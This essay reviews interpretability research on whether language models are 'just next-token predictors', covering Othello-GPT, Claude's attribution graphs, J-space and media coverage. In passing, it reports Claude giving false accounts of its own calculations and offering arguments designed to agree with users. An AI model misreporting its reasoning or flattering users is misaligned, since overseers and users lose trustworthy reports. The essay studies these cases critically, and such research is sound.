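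In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tested Marcus's main objection by repeating the analysis with static word vectors. These are fixed lists of numbers, one per word, that summarise which other words appear nearby. A place name is processed only by averaging the vectors of its words. Probes on these vectors scored 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates, against 0.88 to 0.91 for Llama-2. Most of Llama-2's advantage came from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Both methods were poor at ordering places within a country or people within a century. Barenholtz did not test the interventions or the separate set of American places, on which Llama-2 had done well.

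Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain how word counts can produce a map. They assume that the chance of two words appearing near each other depends on how far apart the things they name are:

P(i and j together) = P(i) × P(j) × C(distance between i and j)

Months are the simplest case. If March appears with April as often as June does with July, and so on around the year, a model that compresses these counts will place the months on a circle. Number them m = 1 to 12 and give each the coordinates (cos 30m°, sin 30m°). The similarity of months m and n, found by multiplying their matching coordinates and adding the results, is then

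cos(30m°) cos(30n°) + sin(30m°) sin(30n°) = cos(30(m − n)°)

If the twelve months are evenly spaced around a circle, the cosine of the angle between two months depends only on the gap between them. It is 0.87 for April and May, and −1 for April and October. Karkada and colleagues found such circles both in word vectors and in large language models. The circle remained even when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months together, because the season also affects how often many other words appear.

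Marcus was therefore largely right about where the map could come from. But the result also makes "surface statistics" a less dismissive phrase, because the statistics of text contain a good deal of geography and a model that learns them learns some of it. The Llama-2 map is still much weaker evidence of a world model than the Othello board. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of a world model excludes anything that an equally simple function could read from the input, and a probe can recover more than half of this result from word vectors alone.

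### From Dallas to Austin

Marcus's example of Dallas, Austin and Texas also appears in Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". It might have learned to associate "Dallas" and "capital" directly with "Austin", or it might have first worked out that Dallas is in Texas.

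The attribution graph showed two paths to "Austin". In one, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce the answer. The other was a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that didn't go through Texas. When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the model named other state capitals, and when they suppressed the "capital" features, it gave answers that weren't capitals.

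The researchers then found the features that represented California when the prompt mentioned Oakland instead of Dallas. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones on the original prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". The text still mentioned Dallas, so the model must have used its internal representation of the state to choose the capital. Similar swaps worked with places that were not American states, though some needed a stronger intervention.

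A system that joins two associations through a middle term can answer questions whose answers it has never read. A sceptic can rightly point out that "Dallas is in Texas" and "Austin is the capital of Texas" are both common associations, and that nothing here requires the model to understand what a state is. A stronger objection is that this is only one prompt, with a shortcut in the graph, although later work has tested the same kind of swap on a larger scale.

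### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. It used two paths at once. One estimated that the answer was near 92. The other used only the last digits, through a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" that promotes answers ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

This works because numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart, so the last digit identifies the exact answer if the estimate is within 5 of it.

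When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: "I added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1, then added the tens". They redrew the graph for the longer conversation and found the same two paths, with no sign of the method Claude had described.

People who reject "it just predicts the next word" can point out that Claude computes the sum instead of looking it up. The last-digit feature is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped predict the year of publication. The first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. A memorised list of sums wouldn't explain why the same feature helps predict the year in a citation.

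Sceptics can cite the same experiment as evidence that Claude's arithmetic is a patchwork of methods. Claude combines a memorised table of one-digit sums with an estimate, which is not a general procedure for numbers of any length. Its explanation is also what one would expect from the slogan, because it repeats what people usually write about addition and doesn't describe what happened inside the model. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to add and to explain addition separately.

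The two sides draw on different parts of the result. The calculation is evidence against the claim that the model contains only surface statistics, while the explanation is a reason to distrust what a model writes about itself. A false explanation does not make the calculation less real, and people are also often wrong about how they reached an answer.

### The same concept in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that Claude stores more than patterns among particular words, which it would have to learn separately in each language. When they asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, many of the same features were central to producing the answer each time. To test this, they replaced the features for "opposite" in all three prompts with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt. Claude then gave a word similar to "small" in the language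 of each prompt. When they replaced the features for "small" with ones for "hot", it answered with a word for "cold", again in the right language.

The sharing isn't complete. Features near the start and end of the network were mostly specific to one language, and the shared features had stronger links to English words than to French or Chinese ones. The swap from opposites to synonyms worked only at about four times the features' normal strength. The experiment shows that the three languages share much of their processing, but not that Claude's concepts are neutral between them.

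### Counting characters to end a line

The clearest case of elaborate computation is in predicting line breaks, a task nobody would call thinking. In text with a fixed line width, such as old emails and legal rulings, a model has to predict where each line will end. The line break is a token, so this is literally next-token prediction. Scott Alexander later used this finding in his essay on the slogan "it's just next-word prediction."

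A person can see when a line is nearly full, but the model receives only tokens, which don't include their lengths. Suppose earlier lines suggest a limit of 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word would add ten, including the space before it and the full stop after it. The line would then have 52 characters, so it should break before that word. To predict this, the model has to count the characters in the current line, estimate the limit, find the difference and compare it with the length of a word it has not yet written.

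Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in a line. The model represents each count as a point on a curve that twists through six dimensions of its activations, rather than as a single number that grows along the line. Ten features cover the curve, each active over its own range of counts, much as "place cells" in a mouse's brain respond to particular locations.

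The curve makes it easy to find how much room is left. In a simplified version with a circle, a count c sits at the angle cθ and a line width k at the angle kθ. An attention head can rotate the count by a fixed amount dθ and then measure how well it lines up with the width:

match = cos((k − c − d)θ)

The match is highest when the line width k exceeds the character count c by d, so a head with d = 8 responds most strongly when eight characters remain. If the count and width were each represented as a single number, their product would keep growing as the count rose, with no peak near the end of the line. Claude has several such heads with different values of d, and together they give a precise estimate of the space remaining. Near the end of the network, this space and the length of the next word vary along roughly perpendicular directions, so a single flat boundary separates most cases where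 the word fits from those where it doesn't.

The researchers tested this by removing the six dimensions that hold the count. The model's predictions got much worse when the next token was a line break but hardly changed otherwise. Replacing the activations for 42 characters with those for another count changed whether the model broke the line. Programmers' lists of changes to code use the marker "@@", and some of the heads that count characters treat it as a place to start counting. When the researchers put "@@" in an ordinary sentence, it interfered with these heads' counting and disrupted the prediction of the line break, something like an optical illusion. Most of the 180 pairs of characters they tried had only a moderate effect.

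An n-gram table couldn't do this, because the answer depends on adding up lengths that appear nowhere in the input. But counting characters doesn't require grasping what the text is about, so the study provides little evidence about understanding. Gurnee and colleagues chose a task that the model does very well, partly because they expected its mechanism to be clean, and the mechanisms behind other abilities may be messier. They did not work out how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines or handles next words that span several tokens.

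The details may also differ between models. HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026) repeats part of the study on open models and reports a result that differs from Anthropic's. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* found that a model's size alone does not determine how well it predicts line breaks.

### Words that Claude has ready but doesn't write

Claude can use a character count to decide when to end a line, but that doesn't mean it can report the count. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) examines which of its internal representations a model can put into words, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

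Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, is named after a table in calculus that records how each output of a system responds to a small change in each input. For each layer, they calculated how small changes in the activations would affect the final activations at the same token and later ones. They averaged the results over 1,000 pieces of text, to remove what was specific to any one of them:

J = average of (change in final activations ÷ change in activations at this layer)

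Multiplying a layer's activations by J and converting the result into token scores gives a ranked list of words the model is inclined to write, now or later. Each word corresponds to a direction in the activations, and the researchers use the term "J-space" for the part of the activations made up of a small number of these directions at a time. The J-space typically holds about 25 words at once and never accounts for more than a tenth of the variation in the activations.

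Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answered "8". In the middle layers, the J-lens showed "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer became "6". They ran similar tests, like the swap from Texas to California, on 50 questions that each needed an unstated middle step. The new answer became the model's top answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in Haiku 4.5. Swapping the middle step also took effect at an earlier layer than swapping the answer, so the direction for "ant" was probably not just encoding the answer "6".

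Sonnet 4.5 also planned a rhyme for "The soldier marched into the night". It had "fight" in its J-space at the start of the next line and went on to write "Prepared to face the coming fight". Replacing "fight" with "light" in the J-space changed the ending to "morning light", so the planned word also affected the word before it.

The model does some things without depending on the J-space. In one set of tests, the researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French". In another, they gave it text with a fixed line width and replaced numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties.

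| Task | Answer without the swap | Answer with the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | In Spanish | In Spanish |
| Give the number of characters in a line | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | F | S |
| Continue the text with correct line breaks | Breaks at about the right column | Breaks at the same column |

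When the model only had to break lines, no numbers appeared in its J-space. It held the count in another form and put it into words only when a question required it. Similarly, when the researchers removed the strongest J-space directions across many layers, the model could still classify text and answer multiple-choice questions, but it failed almost every question that needed an unstated middle step.

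One objection is that the method is circular. The J-lens picks out directions that make the model write certain words, so changing them should change what it writes. The researchers agree that this is partly true of the model's reports. As a control, they split the full representation of a concept into the small part inside the J-space and the much larger part outside it, then swapped each part at equal strength. Swapping the part inside put the new word among the model's top five answers 59 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for the part outside.

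The basic J-lens can name only concepts that have a single token, and some of its lists make no sense to the researchers. When they swapped one country, month, animal or number for another across a range of questions, the expected answer ranked first in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. They also can't predict which tasks will use the J-space. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the Hugging Face website, asks what is new, given the many earlier claims to have read a model's mind. The paper itself acknowledges that an older and simpler method, the logit lens, finds much of the same structure, though less reliably in the earlier layers.

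Most of the public argument was about consciousness. The researchers compare the J-space to the "global workspace", a theory that the brain runs many specialised processes outside awareness, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared space they can all use. They claim the J-space plays several of the same roles, because the model can report what is in it, bring things into it on request and reason with them. They take no position on whether the model has subjective experience, and they list differences from the brain, including that the model lacks clearly separate specialised processes.

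Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) counted more than 200 uses of the word "conscious" in the paper. Bergmann (2026), in *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI*, observes that both supporters and critics often thought Anthropic was claiming that its models are conscious. The disclaimer was clear, but a paper that uses the word so often was likely to be misread.

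In one experiment, researchers removed part of the J-space, and Claude described its own experience in flatter, more mechanical language. The same thing happened when Claude described the feelings of a person opening a letter. The J-space seems to support writing about experience in general, whoever is supposed to be having it, so the change in Claude's descriptions of itself is only weak evidence that the J-space holds an inner life.

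Anthropic also invited comments from the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) find several close parallels with the human workspace, discuss the limits of those parallels and propose further tests. On their theory, a person is conscious of something when it enters the workspace, "nothing more, nothing less", so a machine could in principle be conscious too. It would need to make information available for flexible use and to monitor itself. Someone who thinks consciousness requires signals to loop back to earlier stages of processing could accept the same measurements and reach the opposite conclusion, because a transformer has no such loops while it computes a single token.

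## How did public statements compare with what the papers reported?

Most people who know of these experiments learned about them from an essay, a news report or an interview. The researchers wrote some of these accounts themselves, starting with Kenneth Li's essay on Othello-GPT in January 2023.

### From one Othello network to all language models

In the title of his article for The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, Li asked whether large language models learn world models. His evidence came from a small Othello network that had never processed a sentence. He told the story of the crow that lays out an Othello position in birdseed, said that the crow stood for "a large language model", and later concluded that "these language models are developing world models". The conclusion is sound if "these" means the Othello networks. But his article opened with systems that write code and solve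 logic puzzles, so many readers would have thought he meant those systems.

Elsewhere Li was careful, writing, "We make no comment on whether the crow 'understands' what it hears", and listing things the crow might be missing, such as what makes a good move. He also explained why Othello is a special case. The board is a "sufficient statistic" for the next move, which means that, given the position, the earlier moves add no information about which moves are legal. The researchers knew the board and the rules in advance, so they knew what to look for. Li wrote that with a real language model, researchers know at best a small fraction of the world model behind the text.

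Melanie Mitchell, who did not find the first study convincing, notes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that two prominent researchers posted about it enthusiastically: Chris Olah of Anthropic and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain team. Ng explained his view at length in a 2023 letter to readers of his education company, DeepLearning.AI.

In the letter, *Does AI Understand the World?*, Ng said he had avoided the question because there is no agreed scientific test for understanding. He then called Othello-GPT "a compelling demonstration that LLMs build world models" and concluded that, to some extent, they do understand the world. He knew that the study covered only Othello, but had "little doubt" that models trained on human text build world models too. He based this on behaviour, since a model trained to follow instructions in English can also follow them in other languages, which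 he found very hard to explain without understanding. The later experiments on Claude suggest a more modest explanation. If a model uses many of the same features for a concept in several languages, what it learns in one language can carry over to the others. Ng's point about the lack of an agreed test also applies to whether this counts as understanding.

Ng's claim about Othello also went slightly further than the study. He wrote that the researchers had shown convincingly that the network had discovered both an eight-by-eight board and a specific set of rules. The evidence for the board is good, and Li's essay includes some evidence about its layout. Li took the list of numbers that each square's probe had learned, reduced each list to three dimensions and plotted the 64 results. Neighbouring squares formed a grid shaped like a cloth draped over a ball, which did not appear when he used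 an untrained network. The evidence for the rules is weaker, because nobody has shown that the network has a general rule for flipping discs.

Ng contrasted the network with a "stochastic parrot" that only tries to mimic the statistics of its training data, but Othello-GPT was trained to do exactly that. The finding that it did so by tracking the board shows how much mimicry can require, and gives no reason to think the network was doing something else. Also in 2023, Max Tegmark wrote, without Ng's qualifier "to some extent", that Llama-2 "quite literally" contains a model of the world, the claim that Marcus disputed.

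### "Many words ahead"

In March 2025, Anthropic announced its rhyme finding in an article for general readers, where it asked whether Claude focuses only on the next word or "ever" plans ahead. One clear example is enough to show that it does, and the researchers had one. But the list of results near the top of the article included a broader claim, that "Claude will plan what it will say many words ahead". Two other findings in the list had qualifiers: Claude "sometimes" thinks in a space shared between languages, and "on occasion" it gives a plausible argument designed to agree with the user. The planning claim had no qualifier, although the researchers had found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated.

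"Many words" also somewhat overstates how far ahead the model planned. Six words come between the line break and "rabbit", and the study found no plan that went beyond the end of the next line.

Anthropic added that it had shown planning in poetry, and wrote only that models "may think on much longer horizons" than one word. It also explained in the article that the method captures a fraction of Claude's computation, that the tools may introduce artefacts, and that people need a few hours to understand the results for a prompt of a few dozen words. The article omitted the test on 25 poems, so readers couldn't learn from it how often the planning result held.

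In its public account of the Dallas and Austin example, Anthropic wrote that Claude combines independent facts "rather than regurgitating a memorized response". The attribution graph did show Claude combining facts, but it also contained a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin, which the account left out and which is much closer to a memorised response.

### How journalists told it

Billy Perrigo's report for Time, *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*, contrasted the rhyme finding with the view, held in "at least some quarters", that AI models are "merely sophisticated autocomplete machines". He left open how much further ahead models can plan and repeated Anthropic's warnings about the method. He also reported that when the researchers suppressed a feature for the rhyme sound, the line ended in "jaguar". A starving jaguar makes as much sense as a starving rabbit but doesn't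 rhyme with "grab it", so the feature seems to have determined which of the words that fit the meaning ended the line.

Perrigo was less accurate when he wrote that the new tool showed "in perfect HD" which neurons, features and circuits were active at each step. Researchers can record a model's activations exactly, but the features and circuits come from an imperfect copy of the model.

Olah told Perrigo that people who argue about whether models "understand" or are fancy autocomplete mostly want to ask about mechanism, but lack the language for it. He hoped interpretability would let them make "much more nuanced, specific claims". He also hoped for a "holistic account" of the algorithms inside a model. Anthropic's team has since moved away from trying to understand models' mechanisms fully, and towards research likely to help with safety within 18 months, as Lindsey (2026) explained in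 December in *Interpretability team priorities update*.

Joshua Batson, one of the Anthropic researchers, told MIT Technology Review that the planning in poems "blew me away", and that the model "knows where it's going". The second remark is fair shorthand for the rabbit couplet. He made a larger claim in VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, saying that the work turns "almost philosophical questions" about whether models think, plan or merely regurgitate into "concrete scientific inquiries". This is truest of planning, because researchers can define it by what should happen when they change the planned word. Whether a model is thinking still depends on what "thinking" means, so no intervention can settle that question alone.

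VentureBeat wrote in its full headline that AI "secretly plans ahead and sometimes lies". The plan is secret only in that a model's output doesn't include its activations, and the study found no attempt to conceal it. The claim about lying refers to a separate experiment, in which Claude had to find the cosine of a large number. Claude wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence of one. Anthropic compared this to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshitting, giving an answer without caring whether it is true. A lie would require Claude to have the truth and misrepresent it. The researchers' method also captures only a fraction of the computation, so it could have missed the calculation.

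A subheading in Fast Company Middle East read "LLMs can plan and improvise", although the study had examined planning in only one model. TechSpot named the model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and described some of its methods as odd and "sometimes inhuman", whereas IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* said that Claude handled complex tasks "in ways that resemble human cognition". Both descriptions have some support, because Claude planned rhymes as many poets do, but added 36 and 59 in a way that few people would. IBM also wrote that researchers were watching these processes "in real time", but they had to spend hours analysing each short prompt.

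### An Anthropic researcher speaks to developers

Emmanuel Ameisen, who worked on the Claude study, described it to software developers in an October 2025 podcast, O'Reilly's *Emmanuel Ameisen on LLM Interpretability*. He began with the common knowledge that models predict one token at a time, then said that inside the model, "a lot of the time it's predicting multiple tokens ahead". He added that the model decides what it will say a few tokens from now, and "presumably in a few sentences", to decide what to say now.

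The study had not measured how often Claude plans in ordinary prose, so "a lot of the time" went beyond its evidence. "Presumably" rightly marked the part about sentences as a guess. Ameisen's later work with Michael Hanna found much less planning in smaller open models. Claude may well plan further ahead than those models do, but the difference shows the risk of saying "models" when the evidence comes from one model.

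Ameisen also said that the same neurons respond to "Somebody is tall" and its French version, and that the model uses "the same representations rather than leveraging different patterns". The study found that Claude has some features shared across languages and others specific to one language.

Ameisen's most interesting example was medical. The researchers gave Claude a list of a patient's symptoms and asked it to name, in one word, the next test to run. Features for the symptoms were active, along with groups of features for two possible diseases. Those groups promoted a test that would help tell the diseases apart. As with Texas in the Dallas question, the model had to work out a middle step that it did not write down. Ameisen described this as "a full round of diagnosing someone", but set aside the question of reliability. He was right to do so, because you can't tell from a single prompt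 how often Claude's diagnoses are correct.

He said developers could try the open tools on small models, but that nothing in the research would improve the products they were building at the time.

### Two replies to the slogan in 2026

In an early 2026 column in The Argument, *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, Kelsey Piper replied to Tyler Austin Harper, who had written in The Atlantic that language models produce text by guessing which word is likely to follow another. Piper argued from post-training and from what current models can do, and didn't use any interpretability findings. For comparison, she ran GPT-2, an old model with no post-training, on her laptop. When she asked it who was president in 1880, it continued her question with invented political history. Chatbots answer the question, and will do so in iambic pentameter if asked.

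This shows what post-training is for, but it exaggerates the effect because GPT-2 is also far smaller and older than the chatbots. Piper acknowledged that GPT-2 was a very weak text predictor but still concluded that "almost all of the intelligent behavior" people see in AI comes from work done after the prediction stage. Interpretability experiments give some reason to doubt that. Karvonen's chess networks tracked the board without any post-training. Gemma 2 2B planned ahead in some programming problems before instruction tuning, though it often planned the wrong thing.

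Piper also asked how a model that only produces the most likely next token could write surprising text on request. But when a prompt asks for something surprising, a surprising sentence is a likely continuation. Her example shows that the probabilities depend on the whole prompt, which someone who holds the output reading can accept. She would have needed evidence about how the model calculates those probabilities to show that it does more than look up which words tend to follow others.

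In February, Scott Alexander responded to Piper's column in an Astral Codex Ten essay, arguing that the slogan confuses several levels of explanation. At the outermost level, evolution designed the human brain and companies designed AI. The next level is how each learns. AI learns by next-token prediction, and Alexander takes the brain to learn by predictive coding, a theory on which it constantly predicts its next sensory input. Learning then produces world models and ways of thinking, which rest on strange low-level computations. On this account, people are predictors at the same level as AI is, so the slogan gives no reason to say that only people really think. Alexander uses an interpretability finding, the line-break study, at the lowest level to show that a system trained to predict tokens need not work by consulting a list of token frequencies.

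The study supports that step well, and Alexander reports it fairly, though he calls his own attempt to explain the details "extremely half-hearted". But a system can count characters without any model of what the text describes, so the study does not support his claim about the level above, that the inside of an AI's thoughts "probably looks like a world-model, the same as yours". That claim depends on the analogy with the brain.

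His example of ordinary thinking, for humans and AI alike, is doing mathematics by "carrying the one". Claude said it had used this method to add 36 and 59, but the researchers found that it had used a different one. Although Claude may well carry digits when it writes out its working, the experiment gives reason not to assume that the middle level looks the same in humans and AI. A reader of Astral Codex Ten objected that people also generate and evaluate what they say, and that the comparison with prediction leaves out their motives for saying it.

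Neither Piper nor Alexander mentioned the Othello board or the rhymes. Alexander's example, predicting a line break, is harder to picture than the rabbit in the rhyme example, but it suits his argument better because it is literally next-token prediction.

The J-space paper prompted more public argument that July. Bergmann corrected the misreadings about consciousness, but according to his article's introduction, the research shows how models "think" and "when we can trust them". The second claim goes too far, because the researchers could not yet predict which tasks would use the J-space.

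### Which details disappeared

Where public statements differed from the papers, they mostly changed which model the claim was about, how often something happened, or what the model was said to be doing.

| Finding | Public wording | What the paper supports | What was lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello board | Language models understand the world "to some extent" (Ng) | A small network trained on one game represents the board and uses it | The type of model, and the difference between representing and understanding |
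| Rhyme planning | Claude will plan "many words ahead" (Anthropic) | Claude sometimes plans to the end of the next line | How often, and how far |
| Rhyme planning | "LLMs can plan" (Fast Company Middle East) | Claude 3.5 Haiku can plan a rhyme | The name of the model |
| Dallas to Austin | Combines facts "rather than regurgitating" (Anthropic) | Claude uses a two-step path, alongside a direct shortcut | The shortcut |
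| Shared concepts | "The same representations" in English and French (Ameisen) | Many features are shared and others belong to one language | The features that are not shared |
| Line breaks | Claude's method does not look like a list of token frequencies (Alexander) | The same | Nothing important |

Li, Anthropic and Ameisen all made public statements that went beyond what the studies had established, usually close to a more careful one. Journalists were not responsible for most of the overstatement. Part of the problem is grammar, because "Claude plans its rhymes" sounds like it describes a habit, even to a reader who has just been told about a single couplet. It would have been just as easy to write that, in about half of the poems, Claude had a rhyme word ready before it began the line.

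A statement can also go beyond the evidence and later turn out to be partly right. In March 2025, nobody had shown that language models in general plan rhymes. By 2026, Maar and colleagues had found evidence of some preparation for a rhyme in 23 open models, and the claim that "LLMs can plan" is now defensible for some models and tasks. Later work has done less to support Ng's conclusion. Better probes confirmed that Othello-GPT has an internal board, but they tested only that model.

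### Where sceptics overstated in turn

Harper's article came out in June 2025, about three months after the rhyme study. In the passages that The Argument quotes, he wrote that language models "do not, cannot, and will not" understand anything, and that they write "not by thinking but by making statistically informed guesses" about the next word. The part about guesses describes the output correctly. "Not by thinking" is a claim about what happens inside the model, and it does not follow from the model producing text one token at a time. "Cannot" and "will not" also cover models that nobody has built.

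*Against LLM Reductionism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns against this kind of claim. It advises against confidently predicting what language models will be able to do, and against assuming that something must or can't happen inside one. The warning applies equally to Ng's "little doubt".

One reader who objected to Piper's column reasoned the same way as Harper. The reader wrote that all language models are next-token predictors at every stage and that post-training only shifts the probabilities. Both statements are true if they are about the output. The reader then treated the impression of anything more as an illusion that AI companies had paid for. But a shift in the probabilities has to come from some change in how the model computes them, and that change could be trivial or substantial.

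Other sceptics have described a mechanism but got it wrong. *In defense of stochastic parrots* gives an account of training that its author calls "overly simplistic yet defensible". In this account, the model makes a note in a "statistical word ledger", a little database that it manages, whenever it guesses a word wrongly. No such ledger exists, and training adjusts the model's weights instead. The simplification matters because it leaves out what is in dispute. A ledger could not explain, for example, how a network trained without any Othello games opening with C5 still predicted legal moves in such games.

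According to The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*, sceptics such as Marcus also used the idea that models are "just" next-word predictors to argue that further development would soon bring diminishing returns. They expected models to become better approximations of existing human knowledge without another leap in ability. This argument assumes that the training task limits what a model can learn to do. Sometimes it does, but that has to be tested, as Bachmann and Nagarajan did with the star-shaped puzzles.

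## Could the methods show structure that the model does not use?

A sceptic can accept the measurements in these studies and still suspect that the structure came from the tools or from how researchers interpreted the results. For instance, a probe might compute something itself that researchers attribute to the model, or a researcher might label a feature "rabbit" when it does something else. Researchers have checked for such errors, sometimes by running their methods on cases where there was no structure to find.

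### Information the model doesn't need

Ravichander and colleagues (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some networks were trained on data in which the tense of the verb never helped with the answer, yet probes could read the tense from them about as well as from networks that needed it. The same was true of whether the subject or object was singular or plural. Presumably the networks had picked up these properties from the words, and nothing in training made them discard them.

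Only an intervention can show whether a model uses the information a probe detects. For example, most of the models in Ma and Rui's rhyme study had information about the rhyme at the line break, but changing that information there rarely changed the rhyme.

A probe can also learn something the network never represented. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, suggested a check. Suppose a probe reads parts of speech from a network's activations. The researchers give every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "cat" might always count as a verb, and train the same kind of probe on those labels. The network can't have learned them, so any success should come from the probe. They then calculate

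selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the random labels

In a made-up example, a probe that scores 97 per cent on real parts of speech and 92 per cent on random ones has a selectivity of 5 points. One that scores 96 and 70 per cent has a selectivity of 26 points, so its result is better evidence about the network. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than nonlinear ones of similar accuracy. They compared probes to "craftspeople" rather than to thermometers, as earlier researchers had, because a probe's results depend on its own ability to learn a task as well as on the representations it is given.

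Control tasks can mislead too. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in a control task, so the best strategy there is pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe scored about 94 per cent on parts of speech and 74 per cent on random labels. That made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The likely reason is that activations record which word is present, so a probe can use them to look up even a random label.

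Some methods don't train a probe, so they need a different control. Maar and colleagues, for example, got their steering directions by subtracting one average from another. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) tests directions of that kind against both randomly chosen directions and random labels.

### Features from an untrained network

A sparse autoencoder, a relative of the transcoder that Anthropic used on Claude, rewrites a network's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to transformers whose weights were still random. The resulting features scored about as well on automated interpretability tests as features from trained models.

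A random network has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the words it receives, and those words come from real language. A feature that activates on the word "rabbit" may therefore reflect only the input. So a list of recognisable features is poor evidence that a model has learned anything, even if many of the features in a trained model are real.

Researchers can guard against finding structure that the model does not use by running the same method on an untrained copy of the model, as Li and colleagues did with their Othello probes, or by testing what the features do. Claude's "rabbit" feature is harder to dismiss as an artifact of the method, because it was active before the text mentioned a rabbit, and suppressing it changed the line that followed.

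### Interventions that use a dormant pathway

Interventions also have a weakness. In activation patching, researchers run a model on one text, save some of its activations, and insert them while the model processes another text. For example, they might insert activations from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower while the model processes "The Colosseum is in" and check whether its answer changes from Rome to Paris. They often replace only the component of the activations along one direction, hoping to find where the model represents the city.

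Makelov and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can go wrong. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, (a, b). The first is 1 for Paris and −1 for Rome, but no later layer reads it. The second pushes the answer towards Paris whenever it is above zero, but on ordinary text it is always zero. Neither number tells the model which city to name. Now a researcher patches along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2:

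patched = (−1, 0) + [v·(1, 0) − v·(−1, 0)] × v = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The patch has made the second number nonzero, so the model answers "Paris". The researcher wrongly concludes that the model normally stores the city along v. Replacing the whole activation would reveal the mistake, because it would change (−1, 0) to (1, 0) and the model would still answer "Rome". The illusion can also occur when researchers patch several directions at once.

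The risk is greatest when researchers search for the direction that changes the output most. Nanda and colleagues instead took their Othello directions from probes trained only to read the board, so the directions were not chosen for their effect on the moves. It also seems unlikely that a pathway the model does not normally use could produce the right legal moves on so many altered boards, including boards that no real game could reach.

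A related worry is that strong steering can push a model into states that ordinary text never produces. Lindsey and colleagues needed larger injections to replace Texas with places that were not American states, and suggested that the features for those places may fit less naturally into the computation. They also acknowledged that an attribution graph may show a chain of steps that does not exist in the original model, a problem they call "mechanistic unfaithfulness".

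The best protection is to predict a specific change in the model's answer. Almost any strong push to a model's activations could stop it from answering "Austin", but few would make it answer "Sacramento". It also helps to try an equally strong push in a direction that shouldn't have the predicted effect, as Anthropic did when it compared the parts of a concept inside and outside the J-space. Anthropic researchers have since reported, in a preliminary note in *Circuits Updates* (2026), that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether steering with it will change behaviour. This could help identify features that are readable but have little influence.

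### Choosing the examples and naming the features

Researchers choose which results to publish and how to label what they find. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are successes and describe their diagrams as "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications". They published interactive versions of the fuller graphs so that readers could check them.

A label can be wrong even when it fits every example the researcher looked at. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that pushes the output towards "John", both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the John who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the texts that activate the neuron doesn't mention John, so it leaves out the neuron's effect on the output.

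But labels can be tested. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in an open Qwen model, then gave only the descriptions to another model, which could tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This is an easy comparison, because passages on a closely related subject would be harder to tell apart. In a more demanding test, the researchers removed a neuron's activations and substituted ones predicted from its description. When the neuron was strongly active, this repaired 73 per cent of the damage that could be repaired.

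Researchers can guard against selective examples by choosing cases before they know the results and reporting the failures. In this respect, Anthropic's random sample of 25 poems is better evidence than the rabbit couplet, although the paper gives much less detail about those poems.

### How much of a model has anyone explained?

Anthropic's method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, though Lindsey and colleagues say this figure is difficult to quantify precisely. Even in the successful cases, they write, the discoveries capture "only a small fraction of the mechanisms of the model", so the figure does not mean that they have explained a quarter of Claude.

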